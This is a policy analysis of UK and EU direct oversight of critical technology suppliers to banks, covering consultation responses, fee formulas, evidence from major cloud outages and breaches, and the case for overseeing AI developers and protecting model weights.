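The regulators found that some providers did not understand how a failure of their services could harm the financial system. They worried that such providers would follow the letter of the rules and offer certificates without asking whether these addressed the risk. The regulators therefore added an explanation of systemic risk to their guidance.

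| Issue | What respondents wanted | What the regulators decided |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of the fundamental rules | 23 supported covering all services to financial firms; 10 wanted only systemic services | Five of the six rules cover only systemic services |
| Sharing the annual self-assessment | Four wanted customers to see all of it, with redactions; two opposed sharing even a summary | Customers receive all of it, with redactions |
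| First self-assessment | Five doubted that providers could finish it in three months | The deadline stayed, but customers do not receive this version |
| Incident reports | Six objected to reporting events that might have caused disruption but did not | Providers report only events that affected their services or operations |
| Joint exercises with customers | Three wanted to make banks take part | Banks may choose whether to take part, for the time being |

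Most respondents who commented on the scope of the fundamental rules favoured the wider version, but the regulators narrowed the rules. They said some providers might supply hundreds of services to the sector, and applying the rules to every service could be a heavy burden. The count of responses is a rough guide to opinion, because one response from a trade association may represent many companies.

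Twelve respondents thought the regulators had underestimated the costs, but none supplied an alternative estimate. One said that rewriting contracts before they were due for renewal would be expensive, and the legal fees were estimated at about £1 million in follow-up discussions. The regulators replied that CTPs could wait until the normal renewal date.

The regulators estimated that the regime would bring the UK a net benefit of between £5 million and £62 million a year. They cited the cost of past disruptions at Royal Bank of Scotland in 2012 (£158 million), Tesco's bank in 2016 (£22.7 million) and TSB in 2018 (£387.5 million). Preventing one incident like TSB's would pay for a good deal of oversight. But each incident affected a single banking group, so the figures do not show how often a shared provider would fail or how many failures oversight would prevent.

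### Duplicated rules

The need for the UK regime to fit with others, especially DORA, was among the points respondents raised most often and most strongly. Otherwise, a hyperscaler that serves banks in many countries could have to report the same outage or run the same test for several authorities, using a different format for each.

The UK regulators made some concessions. A CTP may reuse an incident report written for another authority if it contains everything the UK rules require. The regulators may also invite foreign authorities to observe a CTP's exercises with its customers. On its page *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)*, the Bank of England promises to "seek to minimise burdens" on providers while focusing on risks to stability. The memorandum between UK and EU authorities also covers coordination during power outages and cyber-attacks, according to the law firm CMS's *FCA/BoE/PRA/EBA/EIOPA/ESMA*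 (2026).

But the UK regulators refused to drop direct incident reporting. One respondent had pointed out that neither DORA nor the comparable US rule requires providers to report incidents directly to regulators. The regulators answered that without such reports they could not respond quickly to a failure affecting many firms, and that compatibility with those rules mattered only if it did not undermine the regime's purpose.

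Some providers wanted less duplication without more sharing between authorities. Two respondents objected to UK regulators asking CTPs for information they had already given to foreign authorities, and suggested that the regulators get it from those authorities or attach conditions to their requests. The regulators noted that the same respondents had called for cross-border coordination. The respondents' concern is reasonable because the information might include details about customers outside the UK. But authorities will have to duplicate requests if they are not allowed to share the information they receive.

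In the EU, companies also complained that the designation criteria covered too many providers. Linklaters reports that respondents to the Commission's consultation thought the criteria were too low and took too little account of a provider's size and nature. The Commission left them largely unchanged.

The first four UK designations drew polite statements. Thomas quotes Microsoft and AWS promising to comply, Google saying that the framework could increase trust, and Oracle supporting its aim. These statements are weak evidence of the burden, since a company is unlikely to criticise its new overseers on the day they are appointed. The consultation responses are better evidence of the industry's concerns.

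### What EU providers pay

The EU's fee rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1505* (2024). Each year, the ESAs estimate the full cost of oversight, including designations, examinations, follow-up on recommendations and work they delegate to national authorities. They then recover that cost from the designated providers in proportion to turnover:

**Fee = total cost of oversight × the provider's turnover ÷ the turnover of all designated providers**

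Turnover here means revenue in the EU from technology services to financial firms. The minimum fee is €50,000 a year. The fee for 2027 depends on turnover in 2025, and providers must supply audited figures for that turnover by the end of 2026.

Suppose oversight costs €20 million a year and the 19 designated providers together earn €20 billion from EU financial firms. These totals are invented.

| Provider | Turnover from EU financial firms | Share of the total | Yearly fee |
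|---|---|---|---|
| A hyperscaler | €4 billion | 20% | €4 million |
| A small specialist | €30 million | 0.15% | €50,000, because the formula gives only €30,000 |

The hyperscaler's fee is 0.1% of its revenue from these customers, so it is likely to matter much less to a large provider than the cost of repairs the overseers recommend.

A provider that does not supply separate figures for its financial customers can pay far more, because the Lead Overseer counts the provider's revenue from the same kinds of service to all customers in the EU. If that revenue were €40 billion for the hyperscaler in the example, its share would rise to 71% and its fee to about €14.3 million. If the hyperscaler did not separate out its EU revenue either, the Lead Overseer would use its worldwide revenue.

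The regulation split the cost equally for the first list. With the same invented total, each of the 19 providers would have paid about €1.05 million, or 3.5% of the specialist's relevant revenue but less than 0.03% of the hyperscaler's. A company that joins the list later pays the same flat amount for its first year, reduced if it joins partway through. A company that volunteers also pays €50,000 to apply, which it does not get back if the ESAs reject the application.

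The Commission reasoned that a provider's turnover reflects the work of overseeing it. This is only roughly true, since a small company with complicated systems might take more work than a larger one with simple systems. The fee also doesn't depend on how well a provider manages its risks, so it gives providers no reason to manage them better.

### The UK's unfinished fee model

The UK has not settled how to charge providers for their oversight. On 24 November 2026 the three regulators asked for views in a joint chapter of the FCA's consultation paper CP26/41, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). The consultation runs until 19 January 2027 and covers the principles for charging, the measure of a provider's size, the fee model and the calculation method.

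The regulators also asked CTPs for data on their income from systemic third-party services. This suggests they are considering a charge based on income, as in the EU, but covering a narrower set of services. A provider could then lower its bill by persuading regulators that a service is not systemic. The regulators want the same data from companies that think they may be designated later, but those hoping to avoid designation have little reason to volunteer it.

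UK regulators normally recover their costs from the firms they regulate. The Bank of England raises about 97% of its operating costs through levies and fees, which it divides among groups of payers according to the costs of its different functions. If critical third parties paid nothing, banks and other regulated firms would probably have to pay for their oversight.

Banks may end up paying some of the cost anyway. Nine respondents to the earlier consultation said that CTPs might pass on their compliance costs, and a hyperscaler whose customers cannot easily leave could readily do so. Even then, charging the provider has an advantage over a general levy on finance, because the firms that buy the most cloud services would tend to pay the most, and a small insurer that runs its own machines would pay little or nothing.

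## Evidence on whether direct oversight improves resilience and security

The cost of direct oversight is easier to estimate than its benefit. The UK regulators had to cite failures at individual banking groups to justify their regime. DORA's incident reports now give a better idea of how often suppliers cause incidents, but it is harder to tell whether overseeing suppliers reduces them.

### How many failures start with a supplier

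Third parties caused 29% of the major incidents that financial firms reported in 2025, or about 980 of 3,383, according to the European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs). Around one in five cyber incidents at euro-area banks began with a third party, according to the ECB's *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (Wendelborn, November 2026), as reported in EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026).

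| | ESAs | ECB |
|---|---|---|
| Share from third parties | 29% | About 20% |
| Firms covered | All types of financial firm under DORA | Euro-area banks |
| Period | 2025 | January 2025 to September 2026, at least for its chart of causes |
| What counts | Major technology incidents, both accidents and attacks | "Cyber incidents", a term that also includes accidents |

An incident is "major" under DORA if it seriously harms systems that support critical or important functions. Malicious actions caused only a small share of the major incidents the ECB counted, even though its term sounds narrower. The gap between the figures therefore probably comes from the firms and months they cover and how each authority sorted the causes. The ESAs included failures at other financial firms and at infrastructure providers. Their single year also included two unusual events, a ten-hour outage of the TARGET2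 payment system in February and the blackout in Spain and Portugal in April, which would affect the figures less over a longer period.

The lower figure is not evidence that suppliers have improved. If suppliers cause 300 of 1,000 incidents in one year and 300 of 1,500 in the next, their share falls from 30% to 20% although they are no more reliable.

The count of 980 also overstates the number of separate faults, because one failure at a company that runs core banking systems can appear dozens of times. The ESAs do not say how many of the incidents began at designated providers. They also left out about 15% of the incidents firms had reported, because they had not received final reports on them by February 2026.

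Most of the incidents did little damage. Almost 60% affected fewer than 1,000 clients, and only 30 incidents affected more than a million transactions. The ECB said that no cyber incident had yet become systemic in euro-area banking. Direct oversight is mainly meant to prevent rare disasters, so a year of ordinary incidents is weak evidence of whether it works.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

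The outage at AWS's data centres in northern Virginia on 20 October 2025 is a closer example of a widely shared provider failing. It lasted about fourteen and a half hours, from 7:48 a.m. to 10:20 p.m. London time, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

DynamoDB is a database that AWS rents to customers and also uses to run many of its own services. Programs find it through the domain name system (DNS), which translates a name into the numerical addresses of machines. AWS keeps the addresses up to date automatically. One program writes plans that list the machines in use, and three copies of a second program put those plans into effect. The copies run in separate groups of data centres so that one can fail without stopping the others. They interfered with one another in an unlikely sequence:

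1. One copy checked that its plan was newer than the last one, then took unusually long to apply it.
2. A second copy applied a much newer plan and began to delete outdated ones.
3. The slow copy, relying on its earlier check, overwrote the new plan with its old one.
4. The second copy deleted the old plan. This removed every address for DynamoDB in the region and left the system unable to repair itself.

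Engineers restored the addresses by hand after about two hours and 40 minutes, but other systems had failed in the meantime. The system that manages AWS's physical servers depends on DynamoDB. When the database came back, this system had so many servers to re-register that it fell behind and stopped making progress, and AWS had no established procedure for recovering from that. Rented machines that were already running stayed healthy, but customers had trouble starting new ones for most of the day. Faulty health checks then disconnected working equipment.

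Some of the effects reached customers who kept nothing in Virginia. For about an hour and a half, customers in every AWS region who used one type of login could not query Redshift, a data analysis service, because a defect made Redshift rely on the login system in Virginia. A bank in Frankfurt could have audited its own service carefully without finding the defect.

TechInformed reported that British customers of Lloyds and Halifax lost access during the Amazon outage, and that complaints about several services jumped at around 8:11 a.m. In the United States, the outage hit the crypto exchange Coinbase and the broker Robinhood (Weiss, 2025, *Coinbase, Robinhood down as Amazon outage briefly cripples the internet*). It also affected the payment app Venmo and the financial technology company Chime, according to The Paypers. Retail Banker International reported that customers of the Australian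 bank ANZ had trouble on and off for much of the day. Payment Expert's live log (2025) shows that disruption at UK banks was almost back to normal levels by 11 a.m. and that the payments company Square had recovered by 11:15.

### What designation would have required of AWS

Neither regime covered AWS that day. The ESAs designated it four weeks later, and the UK Treasury almost nine months later.

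| | What the UK rules would have required | What happened without them |
|---|---|---|
| Before the outage | A map of what each systemic service depends on, a limit on tolerable disruption, and tests of severe scenarios | AWS had tested its systems at scale, but had no set procedure for the server-management failure |
| During it | Prompt reports to regulators and affected financial firms, with the firms' names going to the regulators | AWS posted updates, and government officials contacted it |
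| Afterwards | A final report, normally within 30 working days, so by about 1 December | AWS published its account within about a week |
| Repairs | Regulators could check them or order others | AWS chose its own repairs |

The tests would probably have missed the original fault, which depended on unlucky timing. They had a better chance of revealing the missing recovery procedure, because UK scenario tests start from the assumption that something important has already failed. About 80% of the outage came after engineers had repaired DynamoDB, so a rehearsed recovery might have shortened it considerably. British banks would have gained less, since most of their trouble came in the first three hours.

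In the EU, a Lead Overseer would have relied on financial firms for the first news of the outage, but could then have recommended changes.

After its outage, AWS switched off the faulty automation worldwide, promised to fix it before turning it back on, and said it would test the recovery of its server-management system, all without an overseer. It also has a policy of publishing a summary after any outage with broad and significant effects. A regulator could have checked whether AWS kept its promises and asked which other services had similar weaknesses. But since AWS acted promptly without one, a provider's improvements after an outage are poor evidence of what oversight achieves.

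The UK government had to rely on its ordinary contacts with the company. In a written answer, *Amazon Web Services*, technology minister Narayan (2025) said that officials had communicated with AWS "extensively" during and just after the outage. Computer Weekly reported that Meg Hillier, chair of the Treasury Committee, wrote to ask why the Treasury had not yet designated AWS. A minister told the Treasury Committee (2025) on 4 November that designations would come within a year, the first date the government had given, according to Financial Institutions News' *Treasury responds to criticism over delays in designating critical third parties*. The outage therefore seems to have sped up the oversight.

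### An early test for the UK regime

Google Cloud lost power in London exactly a year after the AWS outage, when Google had been a critical third party for three months. Customers of Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, Bank of Scotland and Revolut were among those who reported problems, according to King (2026), in *Google Cloud outage causes disruption across UK banks*.

According to Neely (2026), in *Revolut and the Google Cloud outage*, the fault affected a single "availability zone", a group of data centres designed to fail separately from its neighbours. Revolut's app and cards were still partly out of order at 5 p.m. Neely, a technology adviser, thought the damage was due as much to design as to bad luck, and noted that the online bank Monzo had built a separate backup bank for such an event. He suggested that regulators ask how the failure of one zone reached so many banks at once.

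The outage is weak evidence against the regime, because Google still had about nine months to complete its first map and scenario tests. Google already had to report incidents, but only to regulators and affected firms, so the public cannot judge how well it complied.

Microsoft, another designated provider, had an outage in November 2026 (Ibrahim, 2026, *Days after Microsoft outage, US banks hit by new technical disruption*). It also had one in October 2025, a week after AWS's, and NatWest was reportedly among the organisations affected, according to PublicTechnology. There were therefore two well-known outages in the autumn before the UK designated any provider and two in the autumn after, which is far too few to reveal a trend.

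### SWIFT and the Bangladesh Bank theft

Central banks have overseen one supplier, SWIFT, for much longer. SWIFT is a payment-messaging cooperative based in Belgium and owned by its member banks. In 1998 the central banks of the G10 group of large economies agreed that the National Bank of Belgium would lead their joint oversight. They relied on persuasion and had no power to fine SWIFT. In 2007 they set out five expectations, covering risk management, information security, reliability, technology planning and communication with users.

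In February 2016 thieves broke into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank. They used its SWIFT connection to send the Federal Reserve Bank of New York 35 forged payment orders for almost $1 billion. Five orders, worth $101 million, went through. Bangladesh soon recovered $20 million that had gone to Sri Lanka, but $81 million reached the Philippines, and most of it disappeared through casinos.

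The thieves hid the theft by tampering with SWIFT software installed at the bank, but did not break into SWIFT's central network. An investigator told Reuters that the bank had no firewall and used cheap second-hand network equipment. In the language of cloud contracts, the customer had failed to secure its own share of the system. Reuters also reported that former SWIFT managers and directors had suspected for years that smaller banks' terminals were a weak point. The overseers expected SWIFT to explain to users their part in managing risk, but this had not been enough to get users to secure their terminals.

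SWIFT launched its Customer Security Programme less than four months after the theft. In 2017 it published 16 mandatory controls, such as separating payment systems from the rest of a bank's network, and 11 advisory ones. Every customer had to declare each year whether it complied, and SWIFT reserved the right to tell supervisors which customers did not comply. Since 2021 an independent assessor has had to support each declaration. SWIFT's overseers began reviewing the programme, and in 2018 an international committee of central banks published a strategy against similar fraud.

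The timing suggests that the theft caused the change, since oversight had existed for 18 years without producing such a programme. Oversight probably helped get banks to comply, because threatening to report a bank to its supervisor only works if the supervisor cares. There is some evidence that the controls worked. SWIFT said in 2019 that the typical attempted fraud had fallen from $10 million or more per payment to between $250,000 and $2 million. But thieves may have chosen smaller sums to avoid attention, and some thefts still succeeded, including one that took about $10 million from Banco de Chile in 2018.

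SWIFT's central network has a good record, which is consistent with effective oversight. But SWIFT is owned by the banks that would suffer if it failed, and that could also explain the record. Hyperscalers are not owned by the banks that depend on them, so persuasion that worked on SWIFT may not work as well on them.

### Examinations of bank suppliers in the United States

American regulators have had direct access to bank suppliers for even longer, since Congress passed the Bank Service Company Act in 1962, when small banks were beginning to share computers. The Act lets federal bank regulators examine work that outside companies do for banks as if the banks did it on their own premises. The regulators examine the largest suppliers jointly, rate them from 1 (best) to 5, and send reports to the suppliers' client banks.

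One such examination became public through a leak. In early 2011 thieves broke into the network of FIS (listed by the EU as Fidelity National Information Services), raised the withdrawal limits on 22 prepaid cards and took $13 million from cash machines. The security journalist Brian Krebs reported in 2013 that regulators had since told FIS's client banks that the break-in went much further than the company had disclosed. Scans in late 2012 had still found more than 10,000 cases of default passwords in use.

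This case gives some support to both sides. The power to examine FIS did not prevent the theft or lead to quick repairs. But the examiners found weaknesses that the client banks could hardly have found themselves, and warned the banks about them. Direct examination clearly gave the banks better information, while its effect on FIS's security is harder to judge.

The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Federal Reserve examiners visited an AWS site in Virginia in April 2019. Amazon let them read some documents on its laptops but not take anything away. A month earlier, a former AWS employee had used a badly configured firewall to copy data on about 106 million people from Capital One's systems on AWS, which the bank had not yet discovered. Regulators fined Capital One $80 million in 2020 because the firewall was the bank's responsibility. The 2025 AWS outage also began in Virginia. American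 regulators had long had the legal power to examine AWS's work for banks, but they do not publish their examinations, so outsiders cannot tell whether they had ever looked at DynamoDB.

Credit unions offer a possible comparison with banks, whose regulators can examine suppliers. The credit unions' regulator, the National Credit Union Administration, had temporary power to do so until the end of 2001. In September 2026 an overheated data centre took 23 credit unions offline, nine months after the agency told a federal council that it might no longer need the power (Pape, 2026, *Overheated data center knocked 23 credit unions offline*). If examinations help, banks should have had fewer supplier failures than similar credit unions since 2002. But many suppliers serve both, so credit unions may benefit from examinations carried out for banks, and a comparison could miss a real effect.

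Regulators have done little to measure the results. In 2023 the inspector general of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the three federal bank regulators, found that the agency had no goals or metrics for judging whether its programme for examining regional suppliers was effective.

### What the Microsoft intrusion revealed

Customers notice an outage at once, but they can less easily tell whether a provider is protecting their data from intruders. The best public evidence on how a hyperscaler protected customer data comes from the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that investigated major incidents. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) examined how hackers linked to China read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary.

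The hackers had obtained a digital signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. Microsoft's systems used such keys to mark logins as genuine, so anyone who held one could forge them. This key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw let it open the email of governments and companies too. Microsoft had intended to retire the key in 2021, but that year it stopped replacing keys by hand after the process caused a major outage, and it had not yet built an automatic system for replacing consumer keys.

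That decision matters for financial oversight because it reduced the risk of an outage but weakened security, and a regulator that watched only for outages might have approved of it.

The State Department discovered the intrusion in June 2023 using detailed logs that it paid extra for. Customers on cheaper plans did not have those logs, so Microsoft's pricing limited their ability to detect a failure in its defences. The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable, blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors, and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. When the Board reported, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key.

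The report supports the view that reputation and competition alone may not make a hyperscaler invest enough in security. Microsoft had strong reasons to protect its largest government customer and still neglected an important control. But the Board also found that other cloud providers with similar customers had controls that Microsoft lacked, so weak incentives cannot be the whole explanation, and management must have mattered too. Google's improvements had also followed an incident, as it rebuilt much of its security after Chinese hackers broke into its network in 2009.

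Microsoft announced its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, five months after the intrusion came to light and while the Board was investigating. In January 2024 it discovered that Russian hackers had got in through an old test account without two-step login and read senior executives' email. The Board published its report in April, and in May Microsoft expanded the initiative and tied part of senior executives' pay to security. By September Microsoft said that the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers were working on the initiative, and that the company now stored its main login-signing keys in protected hardware and replaced them automatically. It also gave more customers detailed logs at no extra charge.

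The new key storage directly addresses the weakness the hackers used. The other figures come from Microsoft and mostly measure effort. In 2025 the researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw that could have let an attacker take control of almost any organisation's Microsoft login directory. Microsoft fixed it within days and found no sign that anyone had used it. The quick repair is encouraging, but the flaw shows that one mistake could still expose many customers at once.

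Two intrusions, a critical public report and pressure from Congress came within a year, so nobody can say how much of the change the Board caused. The expansion a month after its report suggests that publicity had some effect. If so, the European regimes may be losing some of that effect, because their overseers keep most of their findings private. The Board had no power to order repairs or check them later, and the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025.

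*European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reports that in December 2026, after a year of designations in the EU, European authorities were still being urged to act on big technology companies' poor patching.

### What would show an effect

At SWIFT, FIS and Microsoft, change followed an incident, and scrutiny often increased at about the same time. This makes a simple before-and-after comparison misleading. Authorities tend to step in after an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably be better even if they did nothing.

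Serious outages are also too rare to show quickly whether oversight works. Suppose the hyperscalers together have two a year, and oversight prevents a quarter of them. There would be about 20 outages in a decade without oversight and about 15 in a decade with it. But even if oversight had no effect, the second decade would have at least five fewer outages than the first nearly one time in four by chance, so 20 years of records would not settle the question.

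Researchers could learn more, sooner, from evidence about the steps between an inspection and a safer service.

| Useful evidence | What it could show | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents traced to a particular fault at a particular provider | Whether designated providers fail less often | The EU has not yet fully linked its incident reports to its registers of contracts, and UK registers start in March 2027 |
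| The time a provider takes to repair a weakness after overseers find it | Whether findings lead to action | Overseers do not normally publish their recommendations |
| The same scenario test, repeated each year | Whether recovery gets faster | The first UK tests are due in July 2027, and DORA sets no such timetable for providers |
| Simulated break-ins by independent testers | Whether a provider can keep intruders out and notice them | Neither regime publishes comparable results |

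Simulated break-ins are the most important evidence on security because the number of known intrusions depends on how well a provider looks for them. A provider that improves its monitoring may report more break-ins while suffering fewer. Counts of supervisory findings have the same problem. The ECB's latest yearly review found technology and cyber weaknesses at 92% of the banks it supervises directly (Walker, 2026, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*). Such a result after more than a decade of direct supervision could mean that supervision has failed, threats have grown or inspectors have become more thorough.

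The first DORA incident report is a baseline for measuring future trends, as the law firm Katten notes, but it is a poor one. The ESAs designated their first providers in November 2025, so the data include only about ten months without direct oversight. Firms were also still learning how to report. In 2026 the ESAs introduced a reporting tool with automatic checks, which should improve the data but may also change the number of incidents recorded. The ESAs expect linking the reports to the contract registers to help them identify incidents that began at designated providers.

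Because the UK Treasury designated companies in rounds, researchers could compare the first four providers with similar companies designated later to see whether the first group improved sooner. The comparison would be imperfect because the Treasury did not choose the companies at random, and five of the nine designated companies were already under EU oversight when the UK regime was applied to them. When a hyperscaler repairs a system that all its customers share, services outside the regime also improve, which hides part of the benefit.

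The regulators will be able to make some comparisons before anyone else, but they will not have two full annual self-assessments from the same UK provider until late 2028.

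## AI developers as suppliers to banks

The companies on the EU and UK lists mostly sell computing, software and data. Banks have also begun to rely on AI developers, and both regimes could cover them without a new law. DORA applies to suppliers of technology services, which can include access to a model over the internet, and the UK regime applies to suppliers of any service. As of early December 2026, neither list included a specialist AI developer, but EU and UK officials had said that one could be added.

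### How much banks rely on outside AI

Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that financial firms reported in a 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, up from 17% in 2022 (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Among "high-materiality" systems, roughly those that matter most to the firm, the share rose from 35% in 2024 to 53% in 2026. The number of high-materiality systems also grew, so if the 2024 and 2026 surveys are comparable, firms had at least 50% more of them from outside suppliers than in 2024.

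These figures do not show how many of the systems run on a frontier model or how many banks share a developer. The ten firms with the most AI systems had 43% of the total, so a supplier could contribute to many systems while serving few banks.

In April 2026 the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, Breeden (2026), wrote in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that firms had not yet adopted generative AI, or AI that acts on its own, in a way that would create a systemic risk. But she expected the risks to grow, perhaps rapidly. Firms seem to agree that they will grow. In the survey, 40% rated their dependence on critical third parties as a high or severe concern, and 63% expected to do so within one to three years.

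### What officials said in Paris

Representatives of the three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) discussed DORA's progress at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026. According to the fullest account, Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026), officials indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria for designation in future. Marc Andries, the joint oversight director for DORA, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining the framework. The officials announced no designation and gave no timetable. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) reports that DORA "could eventually reach" these companies.

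A developer could still argue against designation because the ESAs' numerical tests count only services that support critical or important functions. Business Quarter gives research, software development and customer operations as examples of where financial firms use AI. A model that drafted research notes for every bank in Europe might therefore not count.

A developer could also argue that banks can easily replace its model with a rival's. This is more plausible for AI than for payment systems, since several companies sell models with similar abilities. But two models may respond differently to the same instructions, so a bank that uses one to check payments would have to test the replacement before relying on it. The argument weakens as banks build more of their procedures around one model.

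Business Quarter does not say which companies were interested or why. One likely reason is commercial, since a developer might hope that official oversight would reassure banks. In the UK survey, concerns about security and resilience were the most common major constraint on buying outside AI, cited by 40% of respondents. DORA lets a company apply for designation and then decline the overseers' recommendations, so a developer's interest does not mean it would accept costly changes.

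### The Treasury Committee's deadline

On 20 January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. The committee did not understand why the Treasury had been so slow to use its powers. It also wanted the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee to monitor progress and, if necessary, make a formal recommendation to the Treasury.

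According to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026), the Treasury replied that it was gathering evidence and expected to make its first decisions in 2026. In that summary, the Treasury did not promise to designate an AI developer. The Bank rejected the committee's charge that it was taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. Breeden confirmed that an AI supplier could become a critical third party (CTP) if a failure or disruption of its services would threaten financial stability.

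By early December the Treasury had acted on the half of the recommendation that concerned cloud providers. None of the nine CTPs is a specialist AI developer. Google develops frontier models as well as renting out computers, so the UK regulators could oversee its AI services to banks if they considered those services systemic. They cannot oversee OpenAI or Anthropic in this way because neither is a CTP.

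The Treasury could still designate a developer before the end of the year, but a case normally takes about six months, so one would already have to be well advanced. Firms' new registers of material suppliers should provide better evidence in 2027. Morrison Foerster notes that the FCA expects the registers to help it identify future critical third parties.

### A chain from the bank to the host

Registers work best when a bank buys directly from the company it depends on, but with AI there may be other companies in between. Suppose a bank buys a program from a software company to check payments for signs of fraud. The program sends details of each payment to a developer's model, which runs on machines that the developer rents from its host, a hyperscaler. Suppose also that no authority has designated the software company or the developer.

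| Company | What the authorities can see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Its systems, contracts and incident reports | Inspect it and give it orders |
| Software company | Its name in the bank's register | Press the bank to manage the risk |
| Developer | Its name, if the bank or another source records it as a subcontractor | Press the bank, which has no contract with the developer |
| Host | Its services to financial firms, but not necessarily its place in this chain | Examine those services, then recommend repairs (EU) or order them (UK) |

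The authorities have direct powers over the bank and the host, but know least about the companies between them. The host may not be able to supply the missing information, because UK rules require it to map what its own systemic services depend on, but not which banks depend on its customers' customers.

Registers that list only direct suppliers could hide a common dependence on one AI developer. Suppose 50 banks each use one of ten fraud programs, with five banks per program, and eight of the programs call the same developer's model. The registers would show each software company serving 10% of the banks and the developer serving none, although 40 banks, or 80%, depend on the developer. The ESAs could count this indirect reliance only if they knew about it.

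Banks are not well placed to find it for them. Only 24% of firms in the UK survey said they had deep knowledge of their third-party AI systems, compared with 77% for systems they built themselves. Wraight reports that 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and their contracts.

If a bank buys the model through a hyperscaler's own cloud service, the hyperscaler is the bank's direct supplier and the developer supplies the hyperscaler. If the UK regulators treated that service as systemic and the developer as essential to it, their supply-chain rule would give them some influence over the developer even if they didn't designate it.

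For some models, regulators may have no developer to oversee. Several Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download, and a bank that runs such a model itself needs no contract with the developer, so regulators have to ask the bank. American and European regulators have been questioning banks about AI agents, models built in China and plans for recovering from cyber-attacks, according to a Reuters report relayed in *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks* (Constantin, 2026).

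### When the model stops

Suppose the model fails at 9 a.m. and stays down for six hours. The 40 banks must hold payments back, let them through unchecked or find staff to review them. The banks notice at once, and the failure also harms people waiting for wages or trying to complete a house purchase. Both regimes exist to deal with this kind of failure.

Overseeing the host would help if its machines failed. A UK host would have to report the incident, though it might know only that the developer had lost service, not which banks had. If the developer released a faulty update, the host's machines would keep working and the host would have nothing to report, so the authorities would learn of the failure from the banks.

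Designating the developer would close much of that gap. The UK duties to report incidents, rehearse recovery and test updates suit developers and cloud providers equally well, because banks need uninterrupted service from both.

### When someone copies the weights

Intruders could steal an AI model without disrupting the banks that use it. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model on suitable machines. Suppose intruders spend three weeks copying the weights from the host's storage. The original files stay in place, and the model checks payments as accurately as before. The banks lose no data, and their payments still go through on time.

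| | Six-hour outage | Silent theft of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Service to banks | Stops | Continues normally |
| Who notices | Banks and their customers, at once | The developer or host, if their monitoring catches it |
| Who loses | Banks, their customers and the developer | The developer, and anyone harmed by later misuse |
| What ends the harm | Restoring the service | Possibly nothing, since the thieves can make more copies |

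Breeden describes the purpose of the UK regime as managing risks from a failure in, or disruption to, a critical third party's services. Harm to the wider economy can also count, but only if it comes from losing the service.

DORA's assessments cover the confidentiality of data, but the law addresses risks to financial firms, and the weights belong to the developer. A bank would, however, have a direct interest in protecting the weights if it had paid to train its own version of the model on its customers' records, because the weights of that version could reveal confidential information.

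In the UK, a designated developer might still have to report the theft. Where an attack causes no outage, the ordinary incident rules cover only financial customers' assets, which would exclude the standard weights. But a CTP must also tell the regulators anything they would reasonably expect to know. Intruders who can copy a model may be able to alter it or shut it down, and regulators would surely expect to hear about that. They could then require better defences to protect the banks' service.

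Overseers might therefore protect the weights without setting out to. Strong login controls, prompt security updates and close monitoring make it harder to steal both a bank's files and a model kept on the same systems. The benefit is smaller if the developer keeps its weights on machines that no bank uses.

### Harm that returns to the banks

The strict division between banks' losses and everyone else's is weak because thieves could use a stolen model against banks. They could remove the developer's safeguards and have the model search for flaws in payment software. Financial authorities already worry about attackers' use of AI. In August 2026 the ESAs called for stronger governance and resilience against cyber risks from advanced models, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU watchdogs urge tougher AI cyber risk controls for financial sector* (2026). The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee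 also monitors the changing cyber threat as one of four AI risks.

So far the authorities have concentrated on preparing the banks. Breeden mentions two published scenarios, in which attackers use new AI technologies, that firms can use in their own tests. These tests are useful whether the attackers stole their model, bought access to it or downloaded it legally, but they do not prevent models from being stolen.

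Hospitals, power companies and governments could also be victims, as well as banks. Suppose better protection for the weights would cost 200 and prevent expected harm of 1,000, of which 50 would fall on the financial system. The protection would be worth buying, but a financial regulator that counted only harm to finance would compare 50 with 200 and find it hard to justify ordering it.

### Where the two aims conflict

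Some measures that prevent outages make theft easier. A developer can protect its service by storing the weights in several data centres, but each copy gives thieves another target. In the next example, each site has a 5% chance of a serious outage and a 1% chance of a theft in a given year. All these events are independent, and the service continues if at least one site is working.

| Sites holding the weights | Chance that every site has an outage during the year | Chance of at least one theft |
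|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 1% |
| Three | About 0.01% | About 3% |

Real sites share software and staff, so the extra copies would probably reduce outages by less than this. An overseer would still favour three sites if it considered only continuity, and a single site if it considered only secrecy. Microsoft's decision to stop replacing its login-signing keys involved a similar trade-off.

Financial oversight would also miss some of the models most worth stealing. A developer may restrict its most capable model to its own researchers while testing it or preparing it for release. No bank depends on that model, so it is neither a systemic service under the UK rules nor a service to financial firms under DORA. Even if the authorities designated the developer because banks use an older model, they would have no clear reason to ask how it protects the newer one.

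## How security is divided between AI developers and their cloud hosts

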